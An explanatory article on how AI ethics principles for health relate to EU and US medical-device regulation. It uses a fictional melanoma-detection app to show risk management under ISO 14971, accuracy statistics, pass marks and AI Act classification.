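# From ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI to medical-device regulation

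## What ethics guidelines ask for and how medical devices are regulated

Ethics guidelines and medical-device regulation both apply to medical software that uses machine learning, a technique by which a program derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. The guidelines are voluntary documents in which expert groups, governments and international organisations say that artificial intelligence (AI) should be safe, fair, transparent, accountable and under human control. Medical-device regulation is older and narrower. It requires anyone who sells a product for a medical purpose to state that purpose, analyse the risks and produce evidence, which an outside assessor usually examines for all but the lowest-risk products. Guideline writers and device assessors worry about many of the same harms, but only the assessors can keep a product off the market.

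### A fictional product

In a hypothetical example, general practitioners use software that reads photographs of skin lesions. The patients are adults with a mole or patch that worries them or their doctor. The doctor photographs the lesion with a phone, and the software computes a score. If the score passes a fixed threshold, the screen shows "suspected melanoma"; otherwise, it shows no flag. Melanoma is a skin cancer that surgeons can usually cure by removing it early, but it can kill once it has spread. The doctor still decides whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist, who may remove the lesion and send it to a laboratory.

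If the software misses a melanoma, a reassured doctor may send the patient home, and the cancer may grow for months before anyone looks again. If it flags a harmless mole, the patient has some anxious weeks and perhaps a biopsy and a scar, and uses an appointment that somebody with cancer could have had. A missed melanoma is far worse for the patient than a false alarm, but false alarms are likely to be far more common because most moles are harmless.

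### The seven requirements of the EU expert group

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group described trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and said it should meet seven "key requirements", though none of them has a threshold that a product could pass or fail.

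1. Human agency and oversight. People should be able to make informed decisions and to oversee the system. A doctor who dislikes the look of a lesion must be free to refer the patient when the software shows no flag.
2. Technical robustness and safety. The system should be accurate, reliable, reproducible and secure, with a fallback when something fails. Two photographs of one mole, taken a minute apart, should give the same result, and a blurred one should prompt a request for another.
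3. Privacy and data governance. Developers should protect personal data, control access to it and look after its quality. A photograph of skin may show a face or a tattoo, and the diagnosis attached to it in the training data may be wrong.
4. Transparency. People should know that they are dealing with AI, learn what it can and cannot do, and get explanations suited to them. If the developers never tested the software on lesions under the nails, the doctor needs to know.
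5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Developers should avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible to people with disabilities and involve those it affects. Software trained mostly on pale skin may miss melanomas on dark skin.
6. Societal and environmental well-being. AI should benefit everyone, including future generations, and be environmentally sustainable. Here the electricity that the software consumes counts, and so does the dermatology waiting list that its referrals lengthen.
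7. Accountability. Someone should answer for the system and its results, auditors should be able to examine its algorithms, data and design, and people should have access to redress. A patient whose melanoma went unflagged should be able to find out who is responsible.

Manufacturers don't have to follow these guidelines. *Recital 27*, in the preamble to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, describes the list as "seven non-binding ethical principles" (reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The expert group turned the list into an assessment checklist in July 2020, but developers fill it in themselves.

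People who accept the list can still disagree about what an item on it means. *Clearing the Fog* (Maccaro, Stokes and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 73 studies of the ethics of medical AI and found that transparency was the most frequent theme, present in 40 of them. In one of those studies, the designers of a system cared mostly about validating the algorithm, while clinicians and patients wanted to understand, at least roughly, how it worked. A manufacturer could meet the designers' idea of transparency with a good test report without helping patients understand the system.

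### The World Health Organization's six principles

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, developed guidance specifically for medicine. In September 2019 it convened experts in ethics, digital technology, law and human rights, along with experts from health ministries, and WHO (2021) announced their guidance on 28 June 2021. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another UN agency, reissued the text a year later with a note that mandatory provisions are outside its scope. In the ITU version, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), the group of 20 experts sets out six principles for developers, health workers and governments. People should stay in control of medical decisions (autonomy), and AI should be safe and benefit both patients and the public. Its workings should be open and understandable, someone should answer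 for the results, and no group should be left out. The last principle is that AI should be "responsive" and sustainable.

Much of this overlaps with the EU list. Privacy has its own heading in the EU text, whereas the WHO experts place it under autonomy, next to informed consent. They go further than the EU on fairness, asking that AI be available and suitable in low- and middle-income countries as well as free of bias, and they devote a box to skin-cancer tools that "exclude people of colour". The experts also extend sustainability to the workplace, asking governments and companies to train health workers for AI and prepare for job losses. They set a demanding standard for transparency by asking developers to publish enough information, before design or deployment, for the public to debate whether and how anyone should use the product.

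Two of the WHO principles resemble device regulation. Under the "responsive" principle, developers and users should continuously assess an AI application during actual use, which the short statement of the EU's seven requirements does not single out. Under the safety principle, the experts expect designers to meet regulators' requirements for safety, accuracy and effectiveness in "well-defined use cases", not for medicine in general. The experts add that AI should cause no harm that an alternative practice could have avoided. For the melanoma software, that means comparing its results with those of unaided general practitioners, which is a harder test than showing that the software is usually right.

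WHO addressed the guidance mainly to health ministries. It has since published regulatory considerations (2023) and separate guidance on large multi-modal models, both listed in BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025). These later documents are also advisory.

### How a device reaches the market in the European Union

Device regulation begins with a "well-defined use case". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), or MDR, defines a device's intended purpose as the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material and in the clinical evaluation. Suppose the instructions for the melanoma software name general practitioners as its users, but the company's website invites people to photograph their own moles at home. The company has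 then claimed home use and needs evidence for it.

Intended purpose also determines whether the MDR applies at all. According to its preamble, software is a device when its manufacturer specifically intends it for a medical purpose. General-purpose software is not a device, even when used in a hospital, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being. The same image-recognition code could therefore be a device in a product that flags melanoma but not in one that sorts holiday pictures. Foreign companies that offer a device online to people in the EU also have to comply. A hospital is exempt from some of the rules if it builds a device for its own patients because no equivalent on the market meets their needs.

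The next step is to determine the software's risk class. The MDR has four classes, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which national regulators coordinate their approaches, uses a similar logic. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* (Crigger, Reinbold and colleagues, 2022) explains that the forum sorts medical software into four categories by the seriousness of the patient's condition and how much weight the software's information has in the decision. The melanoma software is above class I on any reading, but its exact class is open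 to argument because a missed melanoma can kill, yet a doctor decides how to act on the software's output.

The manufacturer then assembles a technical file describing the device, its intended purpose and design, its risks and what the manufacturer has done about them, and the test results. The file also contains the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's assessment of the evidence that the device is safe and performs as claimed. For software, the regulators' forum divides this evidence into three parts. In the case of the melanoma product, scientific validity concerns whether a lesion's appearance in a photograph is related to melanoma, analytical validity whether the software processes the photographs correctly and repeatably, and clinical performance whether its flags agree with the true diagnoses in the patients it is for. Crigger and colleagues report that the forum would accept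 the first two alone for software of negligible risk but would also want clinical data for high-risk software.

In a conformity assessment, the manufacturer shows that a device meets the legal requirements. For most class I devices, the manufacturer declares this itself. From class IIa upwards, a notified body has to take part. This is an independent organisation, often a private company, designated by a national authority and paid by the manufacturer. It audits the manufacturer's quality management system (the written procedures by which the company designs, tests and corrects its products) and examines technical files, more closely for higher classes. If satisfied, it issues a certificate. The manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the product and sell it across the EU.

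Manufacturers' obligations continue after a device is sold. Every manufacturer must have a system for collecting evidence about the device in use (post-market surveillance), a system for reporting incidents, and a qualified person responsible for regulatory compliance. On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform that would relax the classification of certain devices, end the fixed five-year cycle of recertification and make notified bodies' timetables predictable, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* (September 2026). The European Parliament's public health committee has kept most of the proposal and added some changes, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

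In November 2019, the industry association MedTech Europe largely thought that medical-device regulation already did what the ethics guidelines ask. In its response to the expert group, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) in healthcare*, it argued that manufacturers already implement accountability through quality management and surveillance, and robustness through existing standards for software and risk management. The association had an interest in avoiding new rules, so its concessions are stronger evidence than its general claim. It acknowledged that no standard existed for auditing AI that evolves, and it held that the MDR would not apply where a system changes its own performance in use without the manufacturer's involvement. It called fairness essential but declined to discuss it in depth. Maccaro and colleagues add that the MDR covers software with a medical purpose but never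 mentions AI.

### Three routes through the FDA

In the United States, the assessor is a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Crigger and colleagues note that it has authority only over AI that meets the legal definition of a medical device. The manufacturer's claims, known in American terms as intended use, therefore matter as much as they do in Europe. The FDA has three risk classes, and most devices that need its review take one of three routes.

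- 510(k), named after a section of the statute. The manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, the predicate. The intended use must be the same, and any difference in technology must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA then clears the device.
- De Novo. This route is for a new kind of device that has no predicate but only low or moderate risk. The manufacturer shows that general rules for devices, together with any special conditions the FDA sets for the new type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Later products can use the device as their predicate.
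- Premarket approval. This is the route for the highest class, and the most demanding. The manufacturer has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness for the device itself, generally with clinical studies, and cannot rely on resemblance to another product.

The makers of the melanoma software would first look for a predicate, an authorised device that does the same job for the same kind of user. If they found one, they could file a 510(k), and much of the argument would be about how similar the two products are. Otherwise they would ask for De Novo classification, unless the FDA thought the danger of missed cancers too great for that route. A 510(k) clearance therefore means that the FDA found the device similar enough to its predicate, not that it established that patients live longer because of the device.

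### Law, guidance and technical standards

Manufacturers work with several kinds of document that look alike, since all of them use numbered paragraphs and the words "should" or "shall". In practice, they differ in what happens to a company that ignores them.

| Kind of text | Who writes it | What happens if the manufacturer ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Law, such as the MDR | Legislators | The product is illegal to sell. Authorities can order it off the market and impose penalties. |
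| Guidance, such as the FDA's documents on device software | Regulators, to explain how they read the law | No penalty for that alone. The manufacturer has to persuade the reviewer in some other way, often at the cost of questions and delay. |
| Technical standard, such as ISO 14971 on risk management | Standards organisations, through committees of specialists | No penalty for that alone. The manufacturer needs other evidence that the product meets the law. |
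| Ethics guidelines, such as the EU text of 2019 | Expert groups and international organisations | No legal consequence. |

Standards are voluntary, but manufacturers have strong reasons to follow them. Once the EU has cited a standard in its official journal as a harmonised standard, a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The melanoma company could invent its own method of risk management, but it would then have to convince the notified body that the method is as good as the one every competitor uses, and few companies see any gain in that. Changes to the list of harmonised standards therefore matter to manufacturers, so the Commission gave them five years to adapt when it adopted a new batch for devices, as RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reported. Where standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write its own common specifications.

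### Measuring accuracy

"Accuracy" has different meanings in the ethics guidelines and in device law. The KU Leuven legal researcher Biasin observes that the EU expert group meant an AI system's ability to make correct judgements, whereas under device law the manufacturer of medical software should verify that it meets its intended purpose reliably, accurately and consistently in real-world use. Both meanings require measurement, and one overall percentage is not enough. If 2 in 100 photographed lesions are melanomas, a program that never flags anything is right 98% of the time but misses every melanoma.

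Testers therefore count the two kinds of error separately, against a reference such as the laboratory's diagnosis. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. If the developers lower the threshold, the software catches more melanomas but also flags more harmless moles. To set it, they have to decide for themselves how many needless referrals are worth one cancer found early.

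Prevalence, here the share of examined lesions that are melanomas, affects how likely a flagged lesion is to be cancer. Suppose the melanoma software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and general practitioners use it on 1,000 lesions, of which 20 are melanomas. (All figures in this example are invented.) It flags 18 of the melanomas and 196 of the 980 harmless lesions, so only 18 of the 214 flagged lesions, about 8%, are cancer. In a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 340 flags, of which 180, or 53%, are cancer. A manufacturer who tested the software only in the specialist clinic could report those results truthfully and still mislead general practitioners about how likely a flagged lesion is to be cancer in their own practices.

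Any such figure comes from a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. Testers usually report a 95% interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If the software flags 900 of 1,000 melanomas, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with an interval from about 88% to 92%. If it flags 90 of 100, the sensitivity is the same, but the interval is about 83% to 94%. With 18 of 20, the interval is about 70% to 97%, so the software might be missing three melanomas in ten or almost none.

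## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be tested

"Technical robustness and safety" is the second of the EU expert group's seven requirements, but nobody can test it as written. A tester needs to know what input to give the software, what output to expect and how many failures are too many. The manufacturer starts with one concern about one product and narrows it step by step until it specifies all three. The table shows these steps for the fictional melanoma software, starting with a concern about bad photographs.

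| Step | What it adds | In the melanoma software |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The value at stake | Technical robustness |
| Concern in this clinical use | How things could go wrong here | Busy doctors take blurred or dark photographs |
| Hazard | What could hurt someone | A score computed from a photograph that hardly shows the lesion |
| Requirement | What the product must do | Reject such photographs and ask for another |
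| Measure | What to count | Unusable photographs rejected, and usable ones rejected by mistake |
| Threshold | How good is good enough | At least 90% of the unusable ones, at most 10% of the usable ones |
| Test | A way to get the numbers | A trial on 1,200 photographs from general practices |
| Record | Proof that the test took place | A signed report in the technical file |
| Assessor | Somebody else's opinion | The notified body |

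Only the first row comes from the ethics guidelines. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, describe a "principles-to-practices gap" between that row and the rest, and they doubt that anyone will find a universal procedure for closing it. Moreno-Sánchez, Del Ser and colleagues (2025), in *A Design Framework for operationalizing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, blame the gap on how abstract most guidelines are. They add that some properties, such as usability, depend partly on human judgement, so testers need a strict method for collecting opinions as well as a count of errors.

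### From a concern to a hazard

The steps from concern to requirement are part of risk management, for which the standard is ISO 14971. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition, *Medical devices*, in 2019 and confirmed it in March 2025. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven, the convener of the working group behind that edition, finds no difference in content between its requirements and the MDR's on risk management.

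The standard defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

In the melanoma software, the hazard is a score computed from an unreadable photograph. The score alone hurts nobody, but it leads to a hazardous situation when the patient has a melanoma, the software misses it because of the bad photograph, and the doctor sees no flag. The harm is the spread of the untreated cancer.

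Van Vroonhoven explains that manufacturers can split the probability of harm, P, into the probability that the hazardous situation occurs (P1) and the probability that it then leads to harm (P2), so that P = P1 × P2. Suppose that 5% of photographs are unusable, that 2% of lesions are melanomas, and that the software misses half of the melanomas in unusable photographs. (The figures here and in the test below are invented.) P1 is then 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 5 in 10,000 uses. If one in five of those patients comes to harm because the doctor relied on the software's result, P2 is 0.2 and P is 1 in 10,000. At 200,000 uses a year, 20 patients would be harmed each year.

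The company has to consider milder harms too, such as a needless biopsy, because a frequent minor harm can be a larger risk than a rare serious one. Many manufacturers plot such risks on a chart with probability on one axis and severity on the other, and mark some squares as unacceptable. Van Vroonhoven considers these charts useful but warns that they are not a sufficient criterion alone, because the manufacturer also has to take laws and other standards into account.

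If a risk is unacceptable, the manufacturer has to control it, and the standard ranks the options. The best is a design that makes the hazardous situation impossible. Here that might be a clip-on lens with its own lamp, which holds the phone at a fixed distance from the skin. Protective measures come next, such as an automatic check that rejects bad photographs. Warnings and training come last, so a line in the instructions about good lighting would not be enough if the check were feasible. If the company builds the check because it thinks few practices would buy the lens, it should expect the notified body to ask why it did not choose the lens.

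The company must then estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the control in place, and look for new risks that the control has created. For example, a doctor whose photographs the software has rejected three times may give up and treat the lack of a result as good news. The rejection message therefore has to say that the software has not assessed the lesion. If the residual risk is too high and further control is not practicable, the company can try to show that the benefits outweigh the risk. If it can't show this, it has to change the device, narrow the intended use or abandon the product. It also has to judge all the residual risks together, since many small ones can add up to a large one.

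This process covers an ethical concern only if it fits the standard's definition of harm. Van Vroonhoven's examples of harm include unauthorised access to data, so the process covers part of the privacy principle. A patient who never learns that software read the photograph may have a legitimate complaint but has not been injured, so a risk analyst could leave the matter out and still comply with the standard.

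Machine learning has needed extra guidance because its hazards are less familiar than sharp edges and electric shocks. AAMI (2023), an American association for medical instrumentation, published a guide with the British Standards Institution (BSI), based on a 2022 version that the FDA had recognised. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), an international guide, followed in June 2026 and excludes large language models and generative AI. According to BSI, its topics include training data, bias, explainability, autonomy and model drift. The final draft, CEN's *Medical devices* (2026), leaves the requirements of ISO 14971 unchanged, so the guide helps manufacturers think of hazards but adds no duties. That help may still matter a good deal, because a team cannot control a hazard it never thought of. St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues observe in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*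 that identifying risks relies heavily on the competence of the people doing it.

### Testing the software on bad photographs

The company's requirement states that when a photograph is too blurred or too dark to assess, the software shall show no result and shall ask the user to take another. To determine which test photographs fit that description, three dermatologists look at each one separately. A photograph counts as unusable if at least two of them say they could not assess the lesion.

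The test set has 1,200 photographs that general practitioners took in their own surgeries, using phones that the instructions allow. 300 are blurred, 300 are dark and 600 are usable. The developers have seen none of them. The company sets the pass mark before the test. The software must reject at least 90% of the blurred photographs, at least 90% of the dark ones and no more than 10% of the usable ones. To allow for chance, the whole 95% confidence interval for each rate must meet the limit.

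In the first run, the software rejects 288 of the blurred photographs (96%) and only 24 of the usable ones (4%). It rejects 276 of the dark ones (92%), but the interval for that rate runs from about 88% to 95%. The software fails because the true rate could be below 90%.

The engineers raise the minimum brightness for the check. They then test the software on 1,200 new photographs in the same proportions, because they know which of the old ones slipped through and could have adjusted the software to reject those in particular. This time the software passes, rejecting 286 blurred and 285 dark photographs, about 95% of each, with intervals from about 92% to 97%. It also rejects 36 usable ones (6%, with an interval from about 4% to 8%). If doctors replace the rejected photographs with good ones, the expected number of patients harmed by this cause falls from 20 a year to about 1.

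The test report gives the software version, the phones, the origin of the photographs, the dermatologists' verdicts, the date the company set the pass mark, and the results of both runs, including the failed one. The risk management file links the hazard to the check and the check to the report. Van Vroonhoven stresses this traceability because it lets a reader confirm that the manufacturer has dealt with every hazard. An assessor at the notified body can ask to see the test for any hazard on the list, or ask which hazard a particular test addresses.

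### Where the value judgement enters

The company cannot determine from the photographs whether 90% is the right pass mark. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Top management sets the policy behind those criteria, taking account of laws, standards, the state of the art and known stakeholder concerns. The standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so calling a device safe also requires a judgement about which risks are acceptable.

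Of 200,000 photographs a year, 190,000 are usable. Changing the brightness limit means rejecting 6% of these instead of 4%, which adds 3,800 needless retakes. Suppose half of the 10,000 unusable photographs are dark. Rejecting 95% of those instead of 92% stops another 150 bad photographs and, at the rates above, spares about 0.3 patients a year. That is roughly 12,700 needless retakes for each patient spared. At half a minute each, they take a little over 100 hours of doctors' time, which most people would probably think worthwhile. They might not agree about 1,000 hours or 10,000, and a statistician has no special authority to decide how many hours are too many.

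The company also made less obvious value judgements when it chose to count two votes out of three as a verdict, to test blurred and dark photographs separately, and to treat a missed bad photograph as worse than a needless retake. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that developers have to make such decisions at every stage of translating principles into practice and justify each one separately. Wide agreement that AI should be robust, for example, does not justify a pass mark of 90%.

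### What the published methods produce

Several groups have published methods for getting from principles to practice. They differ mostly in what a developer has in hand at the end.

Developers complete the EU expert group's self-assessment list, ALTAI (Assessment List for Trustworthy AI), by answering questions such as whether low accuracy could have damaging consequences. The melanoma company would answer yes, but it might not go on to consider blurred photographs. Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023), in *FUTURE-AI*, object that the list covers AI in general and ignores the particular risks of medicine. ALTAI is best suited to finding concerns, at the top of the chain.

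FUTURE-AI is a set of recommendations intended to improve on earlier guidance. The name stands for its six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Six working groups of three experts each drafted the recommendations, starting from medical imaging, and had 55 after removing overlaps. A survey of an enlarged panel of 72 reduced these to 22 and left 16 points in dispute. Further rounds raised the number to 30, including a "general" group on matters such as privacy and regulation. Another 44 experts who had not taken part in the early stages then commented, and four online meetings in June 2023 dealt with the remaining disputes. By the final vote, the consortium had 117 members from 50 countries, and no recommendation had more than 5% disagreement.

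The group reached this impressive level of agreement partly because the organisers discarded recommendations that drew strong criticism in the survey, mainly those that prescribed specific methods. The group also dropped a proposal that third parties should conduct clinical evaluations, because members thought it impractical on a large scale. The remaining recommendations advise the melanoma company to list the sources of variation in its photographs, train on representative data and test under realistic conditions. This advice is sound, and it comes with examples of techniques and a rating of how strongly it applies to research tools and to products ready for use. Researchers have since used the recommendations as a benchmark in audits. However, they set no pass mark for blurred photographs, and a panel would probably have struggled to agree on one.

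The values-criteria-indicators-observables model produces grades. A group led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, published it in 2020. Users break a value into criteria, and each criterion into indicators that they can check. For each indicator, they list the possible findings, called observables, from best to worst. The group proposed showing the results as letters from A to G, like the energy label on a refrigerator. Under the value of reliability, the melanoma company might have an indicator for the handling of bad photographs. The top grade could require a test on photographs from general practice and a middle grade a test on artificially blurred ones, while software with no check would get the bottom grade. A buyer could use the grades to compare two products, which is hard to do with a list of answers, but someone would still have to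 decide which grade is good enough for software used in cancer care.

ITU's *Good practices for health applications of machine learning* (2022), the product of a joint focus group with WHO, comes closest to an assessor's daily work. It collects laws, standards and guidelines, extracts requirements from them and adds items that an auditor can tick off, most of them listed with the relevant clause of a standard or regulation. Several items together come close to a procedure for the blurred-photograph requirement. The manufacturer should specify the input data, determine how the system behaves when the input falls short, specify what the screen then displays, assess the risk, reduce it, and test whether the measure works. Another item, which cites the EU ethics guidelines as its source, is an assessment of what happens if the output is discriminatory.

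The ITU guidance also tells manufacturers to express their goals as numbers and gives a sensitivity of 97% as an example, but it does not explain when 97% would be appropriate. Like the other three methods, it lets the manufacturer choose the threshold, and it has no legal force.

### Mittelstadt's argument

By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had issued principles for AI, and reviewers had noticed that they resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, disagreed with the many people who found this encouraging. He argued that principles work in medicine because of four features of the profession that AI development lacks. He conceded that a regulatory framework could change this if it gave developers clear duties towards the people their systems affect. Medical software already has a regulatory framework of a kind, which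 makes up for some of the missing features much better than for others.

Device law does least about common aims. Doctors share the goal of promoting the patient's health, and they have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Companies owe that kind of duty to their shareholders. Device law makes the melanoma company show that the benefits of its software outweigh the risks, but it doesn't give the company a fiduciary duty to patients. When the company dropped the clip-on lens because few practices would buy it, it had to defend the remaining risk to an assessor, but it didn't have to put patients before sales.

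Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals led to codes that became habits. Mittelstadt found nothing similar among AI developers, who come from many disciplines and often never see the people their systems affect. Device manufacturers have a shorter tradition, and van Vroonhoven traces the first full version of ISO 14971 to 2000. But their tradition is in safety engineering, and not everyone in it thinks ethics belongs there. St John Lynch and colleagues proposed a model of ethical values for the second edition of IEC 62304, the standard for how companies develop medical software. The committee removed it from the draft because some experts thought ethics irrelevant to a software life cycle, though the members found the model useful and suggested a separate standard on ethics. Many of the developers the researchers interviewed disagreed with the removal. The researchers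 were defending their own proposal, but the episode suggests that the profession has not yet settled the matter.

Device regulation does much more to supply the third feature, proven methods of translating principles into practice. In medicine, ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents turn principles into everyday rules. Mittelstadt found that methods for building values into technology existed, but that researchers had tried them mainly in universities, where they did not have to bring a product to market. By contrast, manufacturers have routinely managed risk under ISO 14971 for decades. However, that experience mostly concerns physical injury, and the international guide that extends the process to bias and explainability is only a few months old.

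Device law helps most with accountability. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that a code of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation enforced it and built it into its culture. A manufacturer that ignores device law can lose its certificate and its market. Enforcement against individuals is weaker. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, but a software engineer usually has no licence, which is why Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems.

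### Passing the test and missing the value

Software can pass every test in its file and still work badly for some patients. Suppose that only 30 of the 600 usable photographs in the second run showed dark skin, and that the check wrongly rejected 15 of them as badly lit. Those 15 are among the 36 rejections the company counted, so the software still passes with a false rejection rate of 6%, although it rejects half of the usable photographs of dark-skinned patients.

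A measure can also miss its target because the software has learned to rely on features unrelated to the disease. Petersen and colleagues mention a melanoma system whose decisions were influenced by surgical markings on the skin. ITU warns of a similar problem when a ruler appears in skin-cancer images. It also warns of "over-curation", in which developers exclude poor-quality scans that are common in practice. A company that did this with its photographs could report high accuracy without knowing how the software performs in a badly lit doctor's surgery.

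Even an honest manufacturer has reason to do only what is needed to pass. Mittelstadt reports that professionals often treat codes as checklists, following the letter rather than the spirit, and there is no obvious reason why manufacturers would treat a technical file differently. Petersen and colleagues think it entirely possible for a device to be approved while being less safe or less fair than it could be. They attribute this to fast-moving technology, imprecise rules, lax evaluation and lobbying. They also found that assessors varied in method and rigour, so one notified body might assess the same file more strictly than another.

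These are good reasons to distrust a pass, but they don't justify going back to principles without measures. If a company only promises robustness, nobody can ever show that it broke the promise, whereas a fixed pass mark can be shown to be inadequate. ISO 14971 also obliges the company to keep checking. According to van Vroonhoven, the manufacturer has to collect information actively after the product goes on sale, without waiting for complaints, and reopen the risk analysis if a new hazard appears or the benefits prove smaller than expected. Anyone at the company or the notified body who asked for the rejections by skin tone would discover the fault with dark skin. Fixing it would take a separate pass mark for those patients and many more than 30 photographs.

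## European Union law: from the 2019 guidelines to binding duties

In 2019 the melanoma company could have ignored the expert group's seven requirements without breaking any law. The EU has since written many of them into the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. However, the Act's main duties for medical devices do not apply until 2 August 2028, and a reform now before the European Parliament could remove most of them before then. In the meantime, the company has to meet the MDR and prepare for AI Act duties that may never apply to it.

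### From recital to article

The AI Act cites the 2019 guidelines in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, which explain a law's aims but create no duties. Recital 27 lists all seven requirements and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. The Act's articles are binding, and Articles 9 to 15 cover most of the seven requirements. They deal with risk management (9), data (10), technical documentation (11), automatic logs (12), information for users (13), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15).

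These seven articles apply only to high-risk AI systems. The Act also bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and requires chatbots and some other systems to disclose that they are AI. It sets separate rules for general-purpose models and does not regulate most other software.

The MDR has its own requirements in Annex I, which every device must meet whether or not it contains AI. The table compares both laws with the 2019 list.

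| Requirement of 2019 | AI Act | MDR Annex I | No binding counterpart in either law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 | None directly; section 5 deals with errors in use | A patient's choice to have no AI involved |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15 | Sections 1 to 4, 15 and 17 | Nothing substantial |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 | Section 17, for IT security only | Patients' control over their data, which is a matter for the EU's data protection law |
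| Transparency | Article 13 | Section 23, on labels and instructions | Telling patients that their doctor used AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10, on bias in data | None by name | Involving the affected groups in the design |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | None that fits software | The whole requirement |
| Accountability | Articles 11, 12 and 17 | Section 3, on documented risk management; other duties are elsewhere in the MDR | Redress, which is mostly a matter for liability law |

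Annex I predates the drafting of the AI Act, but it fits some AI products fairly well. Section 17.3 requires developers of software for mobile devices to consider the screen's size and contrast and the varying light in which people use it. The melanoma company therefore already had a legal reason to test photographs taken in poor light. But Annex I has no specific rules on training data and doesn't mention fairness. A notified body that suspects the software misses melanomas on dark skin has to rely on the general duty that a device be safe and perform as intended.

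The AI Act addresses societal and environmental well-being only through the voluntary codes in Article 95. Article 27 requires some organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Neither helps the melanoma company's patients, because both apply only to sensitive uses on a separate list in Annex III. That list includes recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, but not the examination of moles.

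### How a device becomes a high-risk AI system

A medical device is a high-risk AI system under Article 6(1) of the AI Act if it meets two conditions, according to a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. First, the AI system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a law listed in Annex I. The list includes the MDR and the IVDR, the parallel regulation for tests on samples such as blood. Second, the law covering the product must require a third party to assess it. The melanoma software meets both conditions because it is itself a device and a notified body must assess it.

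The AI Act therefore relies on the MDR to determine a device's risk. A simple statistical model in a class IIa device has to comply with all of Articles 9 to 15, but a sophisticated neural network in a class I device does not if the manufacturer can self-certify the device. Taylor Wessing expects the vast majority of AI-enabled devices to be high-risk as a result, since few of them qualify for self-certification.

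However, AI that is only one part of a larger device does not always make that device a high-risk system. For example, a skin camera might include a program that predicts when its lamp will need replacing. Under a 2026 amendment, that program does not make the camera high-risk as long as its failure would not endanger anyone's health or safety. The same goes for features that serve only convenience, efficiency or quality control.

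### Software under Rule 11

Rule 11 of the MDR sets out how software is classified. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Software that monitors bodily processes is also in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I, but little clinical AI falls there because almost any useful output informs a decision about a patient.

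The rule's wording leaves room for dispute, because many wrong decisions can lead to a death through a chain of unlucky events. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which is made up of national authorities and chaired by the Commission, has tried to narrow the dispute with guidance. The guidance uses two criteria from the international regulators' forum, the patient's condition and the weight of the software's output. If melanoma counts as a critical condition, software that diagnoses it is in class III. Software that guides the next step, such as a referral, is in class IIb, and software that only adds to what the doctor knows is in class IIa.

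The same code could fit all three descriptions. The company might be tempted to say in its instructions that the software "supports the doctor's assessment" and claim class IIa. A competent notified body would point to the words "suspected melanoma" on the screen, ask how a doctor should act on them, and probably insist on at least class IIb.

### One assessment for two laws

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the melanoma company follows the MDR procedure with a notified body, which checks the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment, so the company does not need a second certificate. The authorities must first have confirmed that the body has the necessary AI expertise. The company can keep one technical file, sign one declaration of conformity and use one CE mark.

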